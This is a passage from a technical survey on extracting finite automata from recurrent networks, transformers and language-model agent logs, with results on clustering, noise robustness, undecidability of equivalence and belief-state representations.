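A network's hidden states can form clusters that match an automaton's states without any training, so such clusters don't by themselves show that the network has learned the automaton. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found clusters in networks trained on strings from a small automaton called the Reber grammar. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, ran strings from the same grammar through a network with two hidden units and random weights. Its hidden states also formed clusters, according to the last two symbols read. In the Reber grammar, the last two symbols determine the automaton's state, so each cluster matched a single state.

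This happens because the updates shrink the space. Suppose that *h* lies between 0 and 1, that reading a changes it to *h*/3, and that reading b changes it to *h*/3 + 2/3. The last two symbols then determine which of four separate intervals contains *h*:

| Last two symbols | Interval |
|---|---|
| aa | 0 to 1/9 |
| ba | 2/9 to 1/3 |
| ab | 2/3 to 7/9 |
| bb | 8/9 to 1 |

Clusters are therefore weak evidence of learning when a few recent symbols identify the automaton's state, and better evidence when the state depends on the whole string, as in checking for an even number of b's. In the example, each of the four intervals contains hidden states for both even and odd numbers of b's.

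### The observers' paradox

*Fool's Gold* also contains an argument about observation that Kolen developed with Jordan Pollack. In the example, an observer watches a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. The observer checks the dot's position at regular intervals and writes r if it is to the right of a dividing line and l if it is to the left. The record alternates between runs of r's and runs of l's.

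Kolen calls each run of r's with the following run of l's a sentence. At a fixed speed, at most three sentences occur: *n* r's and *n* l's, *n* r's and *n* + 1 l's, or *n* + 1 r's and *n* l's. He combines the sentences from wheels of many different speeds into one language. To recognise it, a machine must check that two runs of any length differ in length by at most one, which no finite automaton can do. A machine with a stack can do this by adding an item for each r and removing one for each l, so the language is context-free.

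If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, each sentence has three runs whose lengths differ by at most one. A single stack cannot compare all three, because matching the second run against the first uses up the stored items. This language is context-sensitive, a more complex class, although the wheels have not changed.

The example shows that a system's apparent complexity depends partly on how someone observes it. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias makes a dynamical system equivalent to a finite automaton. This conclusion is too strong for many extracted machines. The complex languages arise only from combining wheels of many speeds, and a finite automaton can accept any sequence of the three sentences from a single wheel. Also, when a network accepts or rejects strings, its output unit, not the researcher, determines which hidden states accept.

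Jacobsson reports a further objection from Peter Tiňo, that Kolen divides time into steps as well as space into regions, whereas a recurrent network already moves in steps. Jacobsson thinks the underlying problem remains, because different divisions of a continuous space may still give different results.

Kolen accepted extraction only for an engineer who wants a finite-state machine and will discard the network afterwards, since the network's actual dynamics may not matter in that case. He compared training, which moves through a continuous space of networks towards a discrete machine, to linear programming methods that move through the interior of the permitted region to reach a solution at a corner. This use of extraction is close to Zhou's later category of rule extraction using neural networks. But Kolen pointed out that Angluin's algorithm and others could already learn regular languages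 without a network.

### Networks that tolerate noise

Casey (1996) gave a more favourable answer for networks that perform finite-state computations. He proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* that such a network must organise its state space to mimic the states of the smallest automaton for that computation.

The theorem applies to networks that perform the computation robustly, which means that they stay correct when small disturbances, such as rounding errors, change the hidden state. As *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* explains, each state *q* of the automaton must then have its own region *X*(*q*) of hidden states. The regions are closed, do not overlap, and have non-empty interiors, so each contains at least a small ball of points. For the network to behave as the automaton, three further conditions must hold:

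- The network's starting hidden state lies in the region of the automaton's starting state.
- If the automaton moves from *q* to *q*′ on a symbol, that symbol moves every point of *X*(*q*) into *X*(*q*′).
- Every point of a region gives the output of the corresponding state.

Because of noise, the hidden states can form only finitely many groups of equivalent states. If noise can move the hidden state anywhere within a small distance, all the points within that distance must lead to the same correct answers. Each group therefore contains a ball of at least that radius, and only finitely many such balls fit into a bounded space without overlapping. Suppose a single hidden unit stays between 0 and 1 even with noise, and noise can shift it by up to 0.01 in either direction. Each group then takes up at least 0.02 of the range, so there can be at most 50 groups.

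A network with noise can thus perform only finite-state computations. Casey's original proof of this result contained an error, which *Correction to Proof* (Casey, 1998) fixed.

The theorem also supports the grid method. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues report in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that Casey showed finitely many grid cells are always enough to separate the regions. A sufficiently fine grid will therefore recover the automaton. But Jacobsson notes that this does not help a researcher determine whether an unfamiliar network is computing a regular language.

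Casey also proved that a loop in the automaton, where a symbol leaves a state unchanged, requires an attracting set in the network. In experiments by Tiňo and colleagues, loops appeared as attracting fixed points and longer cycles as attracting periodic orbits. The automaton that accepts strings with an even number of b's has a loop on a at each state and a cycle of length two on b. In a robust network for this language, the hidden state therefore has to be pulled back towards one of two places when the network reads a's, and alternate between them when it reads b's.

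The one-unit network does neither. Reading a leaves *h* unchanged, so nothing corrects a disturbance. If noise can change *h* by 0.001 at each step, 400 a's may take it from 0.9 down to 0.5, where the network wrongly rejects. Reading b moves *h* towards the single value 0.5105 instead of two alternating values. The 35-state machine describes this network exactly when there is no noise, but the network does not perform that machine's computation robustly. A network can therefore have a finite description without being robust, although robustness guarantees that one exists.

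The type of noise also matters. Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, proved that even arbitrarily small noise can reduce such systems to the power of finite automata. Maass and Sontag, in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions*, showed that if the noise reaches a large enough part of the state space, the network cannot recognise even many regular languages, such as the set of strings that begin with 0. At every step, the noise has some chance of erasing the memory of the first symbol, so the network becomes unreliable as strings get longer.

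### Machines that keep growing

In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) looked for a practical way to tell whether a trained network's language is regular. They applied the splitting steps of standard minimisation to the network's reachable hidden states instead of to the states of an extracted machine.

Each round of splitting gives a machine, usually with some uncertain transitions. If every transition becomes certain, there is nothing left to split, and the machine matches the network on every string because each symbol must take both to corresponding states. If the network's language is not regular, the splitting never ends.

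A computer cannot run this procedure exactly on a continuous space. Blair and Pollack therefore replace the space with a grid of points and round each move to the nearest point. The procedure always stops on a grid, so they run it on two grids and compare the sizes of the largest machines. Similar sizes suggest a regular language, and rapid growth suggests a non-regular one.

They trained networks with two hidden units on Tomita's original sets of example strings. The table shows the sizes when each network had learned its examples:

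| Tomita language | States in the correct automaton | States found, 200 × 200 grid | States found, 500 × 500 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 341 | 881 |
| 3 | 5 | 272 | 808 |
| 4 | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| 7 | 5 | 264 | 806 |

Five of the seven networks had apparently learned non-regular languages, although regular languages would also have fitted the examples. With further training, the networks for languages 4 and 6 became regular, and both grids gave the correct number of states. The other three still appeared non-regular after 10,000 passes through the training data. These results are consistent with Merrill and Tsilivis's finding that longer training makes automata easier to extract.

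The change could be abrupt. After 371 passes, the finer grid produced as many as 2,564 states for the language 4 network. The next pass moved the weights a total distance of only 0.004, but the procedure then stopped after three stages with the correct four-state automaton.

The network for language 5 had no obvious clusters, yet both grids gave small machines for it. Even the unfinished machines for the language 2 network showed some definite facts about it, such as that it rejects every string ending in 1. A researcher can therefore learn true rules about a network without a complete finite description of it.

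Blair and Pollack call their results strong empirical evidence, not proof. If the extracted machine grows when the grid is made finer, the finer grid may have revealed more of a large but finite machine, as a fine enough grid does for the one-unit network.

Jacobsson argues that it is more useful to ask how well a finite machine approximates the network, since any real task involves only finitely many strings. He leaves open how to tell whether a poor approximation comes from badly chosen regions of the state space or from the network doing something no finite machine can do.

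### Counting with a continuous state

The standard example of such behaviour is the language of *n* a's followed by *n* b's. An automaton with *k* states must reach the same state after two different numbers of a's between 0 and *k*. If the number of b's that follow matches one of those two numbers, the automaton accepts both strings or rejects both, although only one is in the language.

A single continuous number can store the count if it starts at 1, halves for each a and doubles for each b. After aaa it is 1/8, and after aaabbb it is 1 again.

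Wiles, Blair and Bodén explain in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that trained networks can learn a similar solution. They describe networks, each with two hidden units, that read a series of these strings and predict the next symbol. The first b in each string is unpredictable, but after it the network should predict the remaining b's and then the a that begins the next string.

In one network, each a brings the hidden state closer to an attracting fixed point at (0.44, 0.03), and the state jumps from one side of the point to the other. The first b moves the state close to a repelling fixed point at (0.05, 0.41), and each later b pushes it further away. The last b pushes it across the output boundary, and the network predicts an a.

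Each a multiplies the distance by about 0.775 near the attracting point, and each b multiplies it by about 1.36 near the repelling point. The product of these factors is 1.05, so one movement nearly undoes the other.

Many networks trained on strings with *n* from 1 to 11 also handled 12 and 13, and one reached 18. With a different training method, a network trained on strings up to *n* = 42 generalised to 49. An automaton with a separate state for each count in the training data could not handle these longer strings. The 11-state machines that Jacobsson's CrySSMEx extracted from such networks count only up to ten, the highest count in the strings he recorded, so they do not show how a network would process longer ones.

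Wiles and colleagues also describe networks that learned sequences of *n* a's, *n* b's and *n* c's. While reading the b's, these networks count down along one direction of the state space to predict the first c, and count up along another so that they can later predict the end of the c's. This task belongs to a higher class in the usual hierarchy of languages, but the networks solve it by extending the same mechanism.

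This kind of counting is fragile. When each step multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 0.775, 49 a's reduce it to about four millionths of its original size, so a tiny disturbance can change the count. Training is also unstable, and networks repeatedly found the solution and then lost it, because good weights lie close to the boundary where an attracting point becomes a repelling one.

Casey's theorem implies that such a network cannot count without limit when there is noise. Wiles and colleagues still consider its competence non-regular, just as people understand the rule for nested clauses even though they make mistakes when the nesting is deep.

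### Deciding whether a machine matches a network

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) studies the problem of checking whether a given finite machine exactly matches a network. The networks it considers give a probability for each possible next symbol, including a symbol for the end of the string. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities given to each of its symbols in turn and to the end symbol.

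For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and exact fractions as weights and activations, they proved that no algorithm can decide equivalence in every case. This holds for weighted automata and for probabilistic automata, including deterministic ones. The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program ever stops:

1. Take any program and its input. An earlier result by Siegelmann and Sontag makes it possible to build a recurrent network that runs the program. The network stores the program's memory in the digits of its activations, so it needs unlimited precision.
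2. Add outputs that give "another a" and "end of string" a probability of 1/2 each while the program is running. If the program stops, one hidden unit changes from 0 to 1 and raises the probability of another a to 2/3.
3. Compare this network with a one-state automaton that always gives both a probability of 1/2.

The network and the automaton are equivalent if and only if the program never stops, so an algorithm that could always decide equivalence would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. No algorithm can calculate a distance between such a network and an automaton in every case either, because the distance would be zero exactly when they were equivalent. If the comparison covers only strings up to a given length, the problem is EXP-hard, so any general algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.

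These results do not rule out a proof for a particular network, such as the one-unit network. Marzouk and de la Higuera also leave open whether equivalence is undecidable for sigmoid units.

The problem is easier if the network is "consistent", meaning that its probabilities for all finite strings add up to 1. An algorithm can then decide whether the network and a consistent probabilistic automaton differ by more than a chosen amount *c* on any single string. It checks strings one by one until it finds such a difference, or until the checked strings have a total probability of at least 1 − *c* under both models. Then no remaining string can have a probability above *c* in either model, so the two probabilities can't differ by more than *c*. The algorithm works for any computable activation function.

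However, the largest difference on a single string is a weak measure. For example, one model might give equal probability to all strings of 20 a's and b's that begin with a, and the other to all that begin with b. The two models would never produce the same string, but their probabilities for any string would differ by only about two millionths.

Even this limited comparison can take too long. Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that it is NP-hard when restricted to strings up to a given length. Their proof also covers LSTMs, GRUs and networks whose weights and activations use only two bits.

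### Why finite precision seldom helps

Every real computer stores each activation in a limited number of bits. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, note that a recurrent network with *D* hidden units and *k* bits per unit is therefore a finite automaton with at most 2^(*kD*) states, one for each possible combination of bits. In principle, this removes both Kolen's infinite splitting and the undecidability of equivalence.

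In practice, the finite machine is far too large. Two hidden units with 32 bits each give about 18 billion billion states, and 100 such units give a 964-digit number of states. Minimisation may reduce these to a handful, but it requires listing the states first, which no computer can do.

A finite description can also obscure a simple pattern. Wiles and colleagues point out that a 100-state automaton could describe the network that counted to 49, but so could an attracting point, a repelling point and two matching rates. Only the second description explains why the network could handle strings longer than those in its training data. Similarly, a two-state automaton can recognise strings with an odd number of a's, but an automaton that also limits their length to ten billion symbols needs a vast number of states.

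The exact automaton also depends on how the computer does arithmetic. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that adding the same floating-point numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The same weights could therefore produce different automata on two computers that add in different orders.

Dankowiakowski and Ronca (2025), in *Metric Automata Theory*, try to avoid this dependence. They study systems whose state spaces consist of finitely many separate connected pieces. If such a system's state converges, it eventually stays within one piece. When a system is also robust in their sense, its behaviour on a real computer matches the mathematical description despite rounding.

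Dankowiakowski and Ronca apply the theory to Mamba, a recurrent design for language models. Mamba does well in tests on star-free languages, which are roughly the regular languages that do not require counting in cycles, but it fails on parity, the task of telling whether a count is odd or even. They say Mamba only approximates some of the languages it appears to have learned.

For transformers, an exact automaton can be even larger. Bergsträßer and colleagues study an idealised transformer in which each position takes information from just one other position at a time. A small transformer of this kind can check a counter that runs up to 2^(2^*N*), and its smallest equivalent automaton can be doubly exponentially larger. Deciding whether two such transformers are equivalent is possible but EXPSPACE-complete, so under standard assumptions it can take doubly exponential time.

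## Can finite machines be extracted from transformers and language-model agents?

Methods that cluster hidden states rely on a function that computes the next hidden state from the current one and the next symbol. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have no such function. At each position, a transformer uses a mechanism called attention to collect information directly from other positions in the string, and it draws on the whole input again when another symbol arrives. Language models usually store intermediate results for earlier positions to save time, but this store grows with every symbol, whereas a hidden state has a fixed size.

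L* needs only a network's outputs, so it works as easily on a transformer as on a recurrent network. But Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's method for finding counterexamples compares the proposed automaton with regions of hidden states. To use this method on transformers, researchers first had to choose what to treat as the state.

### Two substitutes for the hidden state

In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Rik Adriaensen and Jaron Maene treat the activation vector just before the transformer's output layer as the state. To find the state after a string, they run the transformer on the entire string. A transition therefore links the states from two separate runs, one on the string and one on the same string with an extra symbol.

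This means that a shared state implies less about two strings in a transformer than in a recurrent network. If two strings bring a recurrent network to exactly the same hidden state, the network will process any continuation identically after either one. In a transformer, two strings can produce the same final vector and still lead to different results after the next symbol, because attention also uses the earlier positions, where the strings differ.

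Adriaensen and Maene trained small transformers with one layer on 10,000 strings of 32 symbols. After each symbol, the transformer had to name the state that the correct automaton would be in. They trained three networks for each language and tested them on the last ten positions of strings of 100 symbols. The table gives averages for five of the seven languages:

| Language | Transformer correct | Machine agrees with transformer | Runs that gave the correct machine |
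|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Repetitions of 01 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 3 of 3 |
| Position on a line of three squares, after moves left and right | 95% | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Strings that start with 1 | 65% | 65% | 2 of 3 |
| Odd number of 1s | 46% | 50% | 2 of 3 |

The transformers in the last row have the same problem as the drifting one-unit network. They made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average and were no better than chance at 100. The search for counterexamples ended before it reached strings long enough to reveal the fault, so two of the three runs returned the correct two-state machine for the language, even though that machine does not describe what the transformer does with long strings.

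In another experiment, Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on strings that belong to the language, so a transformer learning the language of only 1s never saw a 0 in training. On test strings that included 0s, these networks were wrong at every one of the last ten positions. The extracted machines gave the same wrong answers, so their accuracy was zero and their fidelity to the networks was perfect. Extraction showed what the networks had failed to learn, because the machines lacked the "garbage state", the rejecting state that the correct automaton enters after a 0 and never leaves.

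A common measure called sequence accuracy can miss this fault. It counts a string as accepted only if the network classifies every symbol in it as a valid continuation, so the network's behaviour after the first invalid symbol has no effect on the score.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, train a recurrent network to imitate a transformer, then use Weiss and colleagues' method to extract an automaton from the recurrent network. Their transformers are versions of BERT, a language model that adds a special marker to the start of each string and uses the final vector at that marker to represent the whole string. The recurrent network learns to reproduce both these vectors and the transformer's decisions.

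| Language | Transformer correct | Recurrent copy agrees with transformer | Automaton agrees with transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 3 | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Tomita 5 | 53% | 78% | 76% |
| Tomita 6 | 50% | 53% | 76% |
| Binary numbers divisible by 3 | 48% | 65% | 69% |
| Parity | 50% | 50% | 99.6% |

Copying the vectors as well as the decisions helped. With only the decisions copied, the automaton for Tomita 6 agreed with the transformer on just 51 per cent of strings.

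The parity result is puzzling. If the transformer gave nearly every string the same answer, it would be right about half the time on this balanced test set, and a one-state automaton could match it. But the recurrent copy should also have matched it easily, and that copy agreed with the transformer only half the time. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference. The figures of about 70 to 76 per cent are also hard to judge without knowing what share of the strings each transformer accepted.

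For the languages that the transformers had not learned well, the extracted automata had around 30 states, while the correct automata have fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the transformers memorised particular sequences. Size alone does not establish memorisation, because L* adds states for any irregular errors, including errors that the recurrent copy introduced. Adriaensen and Maene object to the copy because the automaton's states correspond to regions of the copy's state space, not the transformer's.

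### Attention as a running average

A recurrent calculation can also reproduce attention exactly, without any training. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, use this fact to connect a simple transformer with the weighted automata described earlier. Their transformer has one layer, which computes three vectors for each symbol: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The result at position *n* is

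*h*ₙ = Σᵢ e^(*q*ₙ·*k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ / Σᵢ e^(*q*ₙ·*k*ᵢ),

where both sums run over positions 1 to *n*. This is a weighted average of the values, in which a position counts for more if its key matches the current query.

A recurrent network can compute the average one symbol at a time if it stores the total weight so far, *W*, and the average so far, *m*. When the next symbol has weight *w* and value *v*, the total becomes *W* + *w* and the average becomes (*Wm* + *wv*)/(*W* + *w*). For example, suppose *a* has weight 1 and value 0, and *b* has weight 3 and value 1. On the string *abb*, the total weight is 1, then 4, then 7. The average is 0, then 3/4, then (4 × 3/4 + 3)/7 = 6/7.

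Agarwal and colleagues divide by the total weight again at the end. This appears to be a slip, because the quantity they store is already an average, and the result holds without that division.

A more important restriction is that the calculation uses the final symbol's query throughout. If the string continues, the new final symbol has its own query, which can change the weight of every earlier position. In this transformer, a query depends only on the symbol, so a recurrent network could keep a separate total and average for each symbol in the alphabet. In a second layer, the query would also depend on what the first layer collected from the rest of the string, so this solution would no longer work. The model also has no information about position, which real transformers need to tell ab from ba at a distance.

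The second step turns the recurrent network into a weighted automaton. Agarwal and colleagues choose a maximum length θ and build a Hankel matrix from all beginnings and endings of up to θ symbols. They then keep the *r* largest parts of its singular value decomposition, which gives an automaton with *r* states. Their theorem has three parts:

- If the matrix has rank *r*, the automaton is exact on all strings of up to θ symbols.
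- If the discarded parts have size at most η, the error on any such string is at most *C*η, where *C* grows polynomially with θ, the size of the alphabet and *r*.
- For probabilities over strings of every length, the total error also includes 2δ, where δ is the probability of strings longer than θ.

The last part holds only if the automaton itself gives little weight to strings longer than θ, a condition missing from the theorem.

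The example shows what the automaton loses. On a string with one b and *n* a's, the average is 3/(*n* + 3). Part of the Hankel matrix is:

| Beginning | Followed by nothing | Followed by a | Followed by aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| ba | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| baa | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.43 |

The three parts of this matrix have sizes of about 1.97, 0.057 and 0.0006, so two states give a good approximation on these strings. But however far the table extends, no row is an exact combination of the others. The full matrix therefore has infinite rank, and no weighted automaton computes this average exactly for all lengths. One weighted automaton could compute the weighted sum of the values and another could compute the total weight, since both are forms of counting, but a weighted automaton cannot divide one by the other.

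Agarwal and colleagues report no experiments. The matrix has a row for every string of up to θ symbols, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), even θ = 2 gives about 2.5 billion rows. They call this exponential growth a fundamental bottleneck and suggest looking for ways to estimate the automaton without building the full matrix.

### Beliefs about a hidden source

Another approach starts with the source of the training data. Suppose a hidden Markov model generates the text. This machine moves at random between hidden states and produces a symbol with each move. An ideal observer who knows the machine but sees only the symbols can assign a probability to each hidden state. These probabilities are the observer's belief state.

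Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give a simple example. The source repeats a cycle of three steps: it produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who starts in the middle of the sequence does not know which step comes next:

| Symbols seen | Next step is 0 | Next step is 1 | Next step is random | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
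|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The current belief and the observed symbol together determine the next belief, so belief states have deterministic transitions like those of an automaton. The first and third rows give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later symbols, so an observer who remembered only the next-symbol prediction could not update it correctly.

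A source with finitely many hidden states can require infinitely many belief states. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3, a source with three hidden states and three symbols. The belief states for this source form a fractal (a pattern with ever finer detail) when plotted as points in a triangle, so no finite automaton can distinguish all of them.

To look for this pattern, they recorded the transformer's residual stream, the 64-dimensional vector that each layer reads and adds to. They then used linear regression to find the plane that best matched the ideal observer's beliefs, and the fractal appeared in it. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared for inputs they had left out of the regression, but vanished when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

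A second source produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next symbol. The last layer alone did not contain the full pattern, but all the layers together did. Shai and colleagues compared distances between the transformer's representations with distances between the true beliefs and found an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear match. The R² was only 0.31 when they used distances between next-symbol predictions instead, so the transformer had kept distinctions that it did not need for its next prediction.

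Regression shows that the information is present, but training may not have put it there. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) obtained similar read-outs of beliefs from untrained transformers.

Later studies examined how transformers could compute beliefs without updating them step by step. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found evidence that attention carries out a partial update in parallel. By adapting the ideal observer's equations to the limits of attention, they predicted the attention pattern and the shapes in the activations. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives a construction that combines the updates in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, so the number of layers it needs grows only logarithmically with input length.

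Real text presumably depends on many hidden variables at once. Five independent sources with three hidden states each have 243 joint states, so a joint belief needs 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs need only ten in total. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers represent the beliefs separately, each in its own set of directions at right angles to the others.

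*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) ran the test on text closer to ordinary language. An existing language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. The active direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens, then changed to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters only on this text.

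The beliefs were harder to recover from this transformer than in the artificial languages. The best layer gave an R² of 0.49, and the read-out identified the active direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the ideal observer. A control transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the read-out's fit therefore required only recognising the eight directions, not knowing the transitions between them.

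The first transformer's average activations for the eight directions were better evidence that it had learned the transitions. These averages used activations measured before the first change in each document. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight points in a ring, the true order fitted the averages best. In the controls, the true order ranked near the middle.

### Keeping the right states apart

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested the states of a sequence model from outside. Like L*, their test uses the principle that two beginnings lead to the same state if exactly the same continuations can follow both. When the correct automaton is known, this gives two tests:

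- For two beginnings that lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations. This is the compression test.
- For two beginnings that lead to different states, the model should allow the continuations that are possible after only one of them in that case alone. This is the distinction test.

In one experiment, researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The state is the current intersection and the destination. A transformer trained on shortest routes almost always chose a legal next turn, and a simple classifier could read the current intersection from its activations about 91 per cent of the time. But it passed the compression test for only about 10 per cent of pairs and recognised only about 20 per cent of the continuations that should distinguish different states. For a transformer trained on random routes, these two figures were about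 50 per cent and nearly 100 per cent.

Because of these failures, the share of valid routes fell from almost all to about two-thirds when detours replaced 1 per cent of the first transformer's turns. Whether each turn was legal had been a weak check, because many different states allow the same next turn. These results are for small models from 2024, but the test applies to any sequence model whose correct automaton is known.

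### What current language models can track

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) describes StateBench, a benchmark in which a model must follow a series of changes to several variables and give their final values. It has four levels of difficulty:

| Level | Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | A variable receives a value once and keeps it | *x* is 4 |
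| Aperiodic | A new value replaces the old one | *x* becomes 2 |
| Soluble | The new value depends on the old one | *x* increases by 5, starting again from 0 after a maximum |
| General finite | Variables exchange values | *x* and *y* swap |

A finite automaton can solve every level if the number of variables and their possible values are fixed. For example, four variables with ten possible values each need at most 10,000 states. The levels' names come from algebra, which also separates what different networks can compute. Transformers with a fixed number of bits per activation can in theory solve only the first level for inputs of every length. An idealised transformer whose precision grows with the input's length can solve exactly the first three, if a standard conjecture about circuits is true. Some versions of Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design for language models, can solve all four.

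The experiments partly followed this pattern. Each network had 275 million parameters and trained on sequences of 8 to 256 changes. Transformers learned the first two levels but made errors on longer sequences, and they did not fully learn the fourth level even at the training lengths. The recurrent networks solved the first three levels at up to 64,000 changes. They also learned the fourth level at the training lengths, but the best stayed accurate only up to about ten times those lengths.

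Leading commercial models did well on the first two levels. On the last two, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna all fell to chance when the inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. An automaton extracted from the models' answers to short problems could describe their behavior correctly on those problems but badly at these lengths, as happened with the small transformers that learned parity.

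Wording is another obstacle to extraction. StateBench presents the same state changes in six forms, including computer code, spreadsheet instructions and people moving between rooms. Two open models with seven billion parameters and several smaller ones did much better on some forms than on others. A machine extracted using one form may therefore fail to describe how the same model behaves on another, even though the correct automaton is the same for both.

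### Machines from agents' action logs

Language-model agents carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a search function or a file editor, and they leave a log of each step. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build finite machines from these logs without looking at any activations:

1. Replace each message in the log with a short label, such as the name of the tool.
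2. Put all the sequences of labels in a prefix tree.
3. Merge all states that follow the same label.
4. Remove any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only one from its state.

In the log "user, search, edit, search, execute", the two searches become one state, which creates a loop from "search" to "edit" and back. Because only the last label matters, the machine always has one state for each label plus a starting state. Across twelve public datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states.

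Such a machine records which actions can directly follow each action. It cannot distinguish an agent's first search from its tenth, or a search after a failed edit from one after a successful edit. Cho and colleagues say the machine describes the observed logs, not the process that generated them. Its predictions almost match those of a table of how often each label follows another.

This simple description still fits the logs closely. On new logs, the machines could follow at least 99.7 per cent of each sequence on average. When Cho and colleagues shuffled the steps of logs from the eight datasets of real logs with known outcomes, the machines rejected at least 99.9 per cent of the shuffled logs.

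To test whether the machines help to predict an agent's next action, Cho and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, the start of a log and the machine's probabilities for what comes next. They compared this with Agent Workflow Memory, a method that supplies typical sequences of steps from successful runs. The table shows how often the language model's first choice was correct:

| Dataset | Type of task | Workflow memory | Machine |
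|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | using websites | 65.5% | 81.2% |
| SWE-smith | programming (synthetic logs) | 74.7% | 100% |
| SWE-agent | programming | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| tau2-bench telecom | customer service | 28.5% | 45.6% |
| tau2-bench retail | customer service | 52.9% | 65.1% |
| tau2-bench airline | customer service | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| ATBench | safety tests | 47.8% | 62.5% |
| OSWorld | using a desktop computer | 55.0% | 70.7% |

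The results depended on how the machine was presented, as well as on the machine itself. On the retail dataset, a full list of states and transitions scored 52.2 per cent, slightly below workflow memory. The version in the table gives only the probabilities and the most common continuations from the current state. Cho and colleagues chose this version using the retail data, so the other seven rows are a fairer comparison.

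They also used the machines to predict whether an agent would fail. A classifier used features of each state, such as how often the agent visited it, how long the agent's messages were there and how many errors occurred, along with measures of how surprising the sequence was. Its score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a successful one, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.94 on the telecom data and 0.80 on SWE-agent. The share of a log that the machine could follow predicted failure no better than guessing, since failed runs also mostly use ordinary transitions.

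Part of this success comes from the additional information. With the same kind of classifier on SWE-agent, features organised by the machine's states scored 0.813, compared with 0.793 for features of the sequence without the machine.

A simpler monitor, meant to stop failing runs early, raised an alarm when an agent repeated itself too much. On SWE-agent, it decided after 32 per cent of a run on average. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, was 0.904. But 84 per cent of the runs failed, so raising an alarm every time would have scored 0.914. On a measure that does not depend on the failure rate, the machine's features scored 0.66 at about the same point in the run, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

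Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and instructions shape these machines more than the language model does. In the customer service tasks, one machine built from the logs of four language models could follow all of those logs completely. This is weak evidence, because the machine already contains nearly every transition in them. The stronger evidence is that machines built separately for each model shared 80 to 92 per cent of their main transitions.

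## Do rules that match a network's behaviour explain how it computes?

A finite machine can give the same answers as a network without working in the same way. Someone who calls such a machine an explanation of the network may be making any of three claims:

- The machine predicts the network's outputs.
- Some simple function maps the network's hidden states onto the machine's states, and the network's steps onto its transitions.
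- The network uses the information in those states to produce its outputs.

Fidelity scores measure only how well the rules match the network's outputs, and only for inputs like those in the test. The same rules can score highly on networks that compute their answers in very different ways. For example, to decide whether a string has an even number of b's, one network might keep track of "even" or "odd" as it reads, while another might count all the b's and check at the end whether the total is even. The same two-state machine predicts the outputs of both networks but describes the steps of only the first. In a third network, a researcher might be able to read the machine's state, "even" or "odd", from a hidden unit that has no effect on the network's answers.

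### Reading an automaton's states from a network

In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) started from a known automaton instead of extracting one. They asked whether a simple function, called a decoder, could map a network's hidden state to the state the automaton would be in after reading the same string.

One study trained a recurrent network on each of about 500 randomly generated regular languages, whose smallest automata had up to 14 states. It then tested how well decoders could identify the automaton's state from the network's. Linear decoders, which separate the states with flat boundaries, did as well as more flexible ones, but neither kind was very accurate, and accuracy fell as the automata got larger.

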